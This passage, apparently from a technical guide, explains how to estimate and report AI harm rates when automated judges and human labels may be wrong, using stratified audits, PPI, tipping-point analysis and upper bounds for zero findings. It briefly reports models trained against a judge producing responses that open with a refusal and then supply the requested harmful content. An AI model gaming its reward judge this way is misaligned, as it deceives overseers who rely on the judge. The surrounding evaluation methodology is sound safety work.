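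Disagreement within a panel isn't a reliable sign of shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that a tester cannot detect an error shared by all the judges from their scores, or the differences between those scores, without an outside reference or further assumptions. The *Coin Flip* audit likewise found that agreement between judges did not mean they were correct.

As with the audits discussed earlier, the outside reference can share the judges' bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to measure this overlap, assuming that a single common factor causes all the shared error. Every real panel it examines fails the preliminary test of the estimator's model. For now, testers have to collect the trusted labels in a way that makes them independent, for example by having experts label outputs without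 seeing any judge's verdict.

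## How should a harm rate be reported when labels are in doubt?

A tester should report a harm rate as an interval and state the assumption about label errors that it depends on. The safest basis for the interval is a random audit of the current model's outputs. The audit must include outputs that the judge passed, because harms the judge missed are usually the largest source of uncertainty. Careful experts also disagree about what is harmful, so the tester should report how many cases were ambiguous. A tester who claims that the rate is below some threshold should also report the smallest amount of label corruption that would undermine the claim.

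### An audit of the running example

The tester again has 10,000 responses and 500 trusted labels. This audit refines the earlier design, in which the tester checked every flagged response and a random sample of the rest.

1. The judge labels every response and gives its confidence in each verdict.
2. The tester sorts the responses into groups, or *strata*. The judge flags 189. Suppose it passes 811 with low confidence and 9,000 with high confidence.
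3. The tester takes all 189 flagged responses and a random 311 of the others, in proportion to the size of each stratum.
4. Experts label these 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels.
5. The tester multiplies the harmful share in each stratum by that stratum's share of all responses, and adds the results.

A typical audit would give these results.

| Stratum | Responses | Audited | Harmful in the audit | Estimated harmful responses |
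|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 189 | 189 | 90 | 90 |
| Passed, low confidence | 811 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, high confidence | 9,000 | 285 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated harm rate is 0.90% instead of 1%, because about 72% of such audits would include none of the ten harmful responses the judge missed.

The interval has to allow for harmful responses that were passed. Its lower end, about 0.7%, counts only the 90 confirmed harms and allows for sampling error. For the upper end, no harm was found in 311 passed responses, but up to about 1.4% of all passed responses could still be harmful. Adding this to the 1.14% upper limit for flagged harms gives about 2.5%. Each of these two upper limits has a 1.25% chance of being too low, so the interval from 0.7% to 2.5% has at least 95% coverage.

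About three-quarters of the estimate's variance comes from sampling the passed responses, because each one in the audit represents about 32 responses, while each flagged one represents only itself. If the tester had instead labeled a simple random sample of 500 responses and found five harmful ones, the interval would be 0.3% to 2.3%. Checking every flag therefore more than doubles the lower end but doesn't reduce the upper end. A tester who cares most about the upper end could check 100 flags and 400 passed responses, which would lower it to about 2.2%.

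Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, prove that this kind of estimate is unbiased even when the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to sort the outputs into strata. Without random selection within each stratum, the labels would put only very loose limits on the harm rate. If the tester had picked the 311 passed responses by hand, the other 9,500 could all be harmful or all harmless, so the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 95.9%.

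Choi and colleagues tested ways of dividing labels between strata by simulating 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions. With 200 labels, giving each stratum the same number led to a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to stratum size cut this to 2.46 points. The theoretically optimal division also gives more labels to strata with more mixed results. Its typical error was 2.41 points, but it requires knowing the results in advance.

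A tester can approximate that optimum with a small pilot audit, but this works poorly for rare harms. Choi and colleagues label ten responses per stratum and add half a success and half a failure to keep the estimated variance above zero. If neither passed stratum has a harmful response among its ten, both get an estimated harm rate of 4.5%, so the tester can't tell from the pilot which one contains more harm. Proportional sampling is simpler, and it lets the tester treat all the passed responses as one sample when calculating the upper limit.

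Their general error bound, which holds for any pattern of right and wrong answers, is also too loose here. With 500 labels, it allows an error of about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Exact binomial limits, like those used above, are much tighter when harm is rare.

### Harms that a judge confidently missed

Sending experts only the verdicts about which the judge is unsure would miss any harmful responses that it confidently calls safe. *Jev-as-a-Reward* used Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm, as the reward in safety training for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%. On the test set mentioned earlier, the human audit found 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently judged safe, or 11% of the harmful responses in the set. Raising the cut-off to 99% would have reduced these misses to about five,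 but 63% of all responses would then have needed a second opinion.

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of two training runs. The researchers stratified these responses by comparing Jev's verdicts with those of a second judge, Qwen3Guard.

| Verdicts | Audited | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 98 | 0.1% after weighting |
| Jev confidently passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 13.3% |
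| Jev uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |

Jev confidently flagged two responses in the sample. The audit found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and the stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others. Even a much better second judge would therefore have been a poor substitute for the human audit.

The first row shows the value and the weakness of weighting. Two of the 98 responses were harmful, and the figures imply that both were among the 83 non-refusals. Non-refusals made up only 5.5% of this stratum in the full training data, so the weighted share is 2/83 × 5.5%, or about 0.1%. The other 94.5% were refusals, but the annotators checked only 15 of them. They found none harmful, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 18% of refusals being harmful. Refusals are usually harmless, but in a run with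 a different judge as the reward, the researchers found many responses that opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content.

The audit's harm rate also depended heavily on how the researchers settled disagreements between annotators. In the second row, 13.3% of responses were harmful by the final label, which followed one designated annotator. The share would be 33.3% if a harmful label from either annotator were enough, and zero if both had to label the response harmful.

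### When the trusted labels are wrong

Suppose a share η (eta) of the trusted labels are wrong, by accident or on purpose. PPI limits the resulting error when the tester fixes the judge's weight λ in advance. The estimate is then the average of the m trusted labels, plus λ times the difference between two averages of the judge's labels.

1. That difference contains only the judge's labels, so wrong trusted labels don't affect it. They don't affect λ either.
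2. Changing one trusted label from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, moves the average of the trusted labels by 1/m.
3. Changing ηm of them moves that average, and so the whole estimate, by at most ηm × 1/m = η.

If the tester estimates λ from the same labels, wrong labels can also change λ, and the error can be somewhat larger. In a stratified audit, wrong labels can move the estimate by at most their total weight. In the audit above, five wrong labels could move the estimate by 1.6 percentage points instead of 1 if all five were on passed responses.

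An estimate of the judge's TPR lacks this protection when it comes from only a few harmful cases. Suppose five of 500 trusted responses are harmful, and the judge flags all five along with five harmless ones. If an annotator wrongly marks five of the unflagged responses as harmful, the estimated TPR falls from 100% to 50%, even though 99% of the trusted labels are right. The Rogan–Gladen correction then divides by a much smaller J. For a set of prompts on which the judge flags 10% of responses, the corrected harm rate rises from 9% to 18%.

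A 1% error in the trusted labels is also serious for PPI when the harm rate itself is 1%. Suppose experts catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless ones. Even if they labelled every response the model produced, the harm rate they measured would be 1.4%. Choi and colleagues show that the tester can correct for this with the same formula as for a judge, using the experts' TPR and FPR. But those rates have to come from still more careful labels, and a larger audit doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the rates.

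A cheaper approach is to have a senior expert recheck a random part of the audit. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the idea behind PPI twice. They use the expert's decisions to correct the ordinary human labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the judge's. In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone, and the confidence intervals kept their stated coverage.

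The expert can recheck disagreements more often than agreements, as long as every response has a known chance of selection. For example, the expert might recheck 90% of the responses on which two annotators disagree and 10% of those on which they agree. Each error found among the agreements then counts ten times. If the expert saw only disagreements, mistakes that both annotators made would stay in the data. The method treats the expert's decision as the truth, so it can't correct the expert's errors.

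Human labels used to check a judge should also be settled before they are compared with the judge's labels, so that the judge can't influence them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two people separately labelled 1,200 responses without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge had labelled them. They then resolved their disagreements by discussion, still without that information, and only afterwards compared their labels with the judge's.

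### How often do careful annotators disagree?

Two annotators can agree on most labels and still produce very different harm rates. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled the same 1,050 responses. They agreed on 92.6%, but one marked 161 responses as harmful (15.3%) and the other marked 103 (9.8%). These figures imply that they agreed mostly on harmless responses, and that both marked 93 of the 171 responses that at least one considered harmful.

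*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this by measuring agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.66 in that study, 0.65 in the study by Chang and colleagues for whether a response was a refusal, and only 0.21 in the Jev audit. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 0.55 for 225 prompts, but these were chosen as borderline cases that a safety classifier got wrong. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models also gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of examples from the BeaverTails dataset.

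Professional training doesn't guarantee that raters will agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses with a shared rubric. Inter-rater reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.09 and 0.30, and it was worst for suicide and self-harm. The differences were consistent, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, for example, while another gave more weight to keeping the user engaged. Averaging their ratings would not settle which philosophy should define harm.

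In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. It also estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in measurement could greatly change such figures.

Clearer rules can help labelers agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a structured rubric reached a reliability of about 0.77. That study used different material from the psychiatrists' study, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference in reliability. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested the effect of clearer rules more directly, on political texts, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They rewrote vague instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and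 agreement among three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. The coders had seen the texts before, which may have contributed to the rise, but crowdworkers who received only the new instructions also disagreed less than those who received the old ones.

### Reporting ambiguous cases

Some cases remain ambiguous even under good rules, so no label for them is simply right or wrong. Nakamura and colleagues propose *ambiguity-aware bounds*, which count every ambiguous case first as harmless and then as harmful:

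share clearly harmful ≤ θ ≤ share clearly harmful + share ambiguous

Suppose the experts in the running example may also answer "ambiguous". Of the 189 flagged responses, they find 70 clearly harmful, 40 ambiguous and 79 clearly harmless. Of the 311 passed responses they checked, they find two ambiguous and the rest clearly harmless. Those two represent about 63 responses, so the harm rate is between 0.70% and 1.73%, a range that yes-or-no answers would have hidden. This range does not yet allow for sampling error.

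Calling a clear case ambiguous only makes these bounds wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous case can make them too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend marking a case as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label remains. For large datasets, they use disagreement among several language models to predict which cases are ambiguous, then correct the predictions using a random sample that people have reviewed. This correction is essential for harm labels because models with a shared blind spot may all agree on an ambiguous case.

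They applied the method to 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to study which countries describe climate change as a security issue. Reviewers found 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous, enough for different reasonable labels to reverse the direction of an estimated effect. That much ambiguity would make the bounds useless for a harm rate near 1%, and the tester would need to rewrite the definition of harm before measuring the rate.

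### How much corruption would overturn the claim?

Suppose a judge flags 0.4% of 10,000 responses, and the developer claims that the harm rate is below 1%. A *tipping-point analysis* finds the smallest ε at which this claim fails. The tester doesn't have to defend one exact value of ε, because readers can compare the tipping point with the values they consider plausible. The tipping point depends on what kind of label error is possible.

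| Possible errors | Highest harm rate | The claim fails at | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can replace any labels | 0.4% + ε | ε = 0.6% | ε = 0.44% |
| Corruption strikes regardless of content | 0.4% / (1 − ε) | ε = 60% | ε = 48% |
| The judge misses some harms | 0.4% / TPR | TPR = 40% | TPR = 52% |

The last column requires 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%. False alarms don't weaken this claim, because they only raise the measured rate above the true one.

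The same claim can hold when nearly half the labels are lost at random but fail after 44 well-chosen changes. Reporting only that the result is "robust to 48% contamination" would therefore badly mislead anyone worried about tampering. The size of the test also matters. With four flags in 1,000 responses, the measured rate is still 0.4%, but a single hidden harm would overturn the claim.

The tester then has to show that the real errors fall short of the tipping point. For tampering, this requires records of who could change the labels, and for missed harms, evidence that the judge catches more than 52% of the harm in this model's outputs. When Gao tested three small chat models as judges, only one caught more than 52% of the harm.

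The tester can avoid assuming anything about the TPR by auditing a random sample of passed responses. If all of about 800 sampled responses are harmless, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the total harm rate is below 1%, provided the trusted labels are correct. If one or two of those labels might be wrong, the tester should repeat the calculation with that many extra harms.

### What does zero mean?

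When a test finds no harm at all, the estimate is zero, but the upper limit isn't. If the harm rate is θ, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent, correctly labelled responses is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the judge catches only some harms, it flags each harmful response with probability TPR, and the limit becomes 3/(n × TPR). The table shows how quickly the limit grows as TPR falls when the judge flags none of the 10,000 responses.

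| What the tester can defend | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Every label is correct | 0.03% |
| The TPR is at least 90% | 0.033% |
| The TPR is at least 45% | 0.067% |
| The judge flagged five of five known harmful responses from the same source | 0.077% |
| Nothing about the judge, but 500 random trusted labels show no harm | 0.6% |
| Someone may have replaced up to 1% of the labels | 1.2% |

In the fourth row, five correct flags only show that the TPR is probably above 48%, and the limit allows for that uncertainty too. In the fifth row, the judge's 10,000 verdicts contribute nothing because the judge might be missing every harm.

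Also, n must be the number of independent results. *Jev-as-a-Reward* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling prompts instead of individual responses, because it has eight responses to each prompt. Suppose 10,000 responses consist of 20 answers to each of 500 prompts. In the extreme case where each prompt's answers are all harmful or all harmless, the test contains only 500 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.6%.

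### Which interval should a tester report?

How to report the harm rate depends on which assumption the tester can defend for the current model. In the table, q is the flagged share, a is the lowest plausible TPR and b is the highest plausible FPR. The formulas don't include sampling error, so the tester still has to add it.

| Assumption about errors | Estimator | Interval to report | Evidence needed |
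|---|---|---|---|
| The judge may err in any way, even differently for each model, but trusted labels are correct | Stratified audit or PPI++, separately for each model | Confidence interval, with binomial limits when few harms turn up | Random selection from the current model's outputs, including passed ones, and blind labelling |
| The judge's TPR and FPR are the same on trusted and test outputs | Rogan–Gladen | Confidence interval that includes uncertainty about both rates | Many trusted labels, especially on harmless outputs, and a reason to expect the same rates |
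| Only limits on the TPR and FPR are known | None | (q − b)/(1 − b) to q/a | Validation on similar outputs, including harms that are hard to recognise |
| Up to ε of labels are corrupt, regardless of content | Middle of the interval | (q − ε)/(1 − ε) to q/(1 − ε) | Records of random assignment, and spot checks |
| Someone may have replaced any labels, up to ε | Flagged share | q − ε to q + ε, with the tipping point | Access logs, and random rechecks after the labels are final |
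| Up to η of trusted labels are wrong | PPI with a fixed weight | Confidence interval widened by η at each end | A second blind labelling, with an expert rechecking a random part |
| Some cases have no single right label | None | Share clearly harmful to share clearly harmful or ambiguous | A written definition of harm, and independent judgements of ambiguity |
| No flags, and a TPR of at least a | Zero | 0 to 3/(n × a) | Independent responses, and proof that the judge catches this model's harms |
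| No flags, and nothing known about the judge | Zero | 0 to 3/m, from m harmless trusted labels | A random audit of passed outputs |
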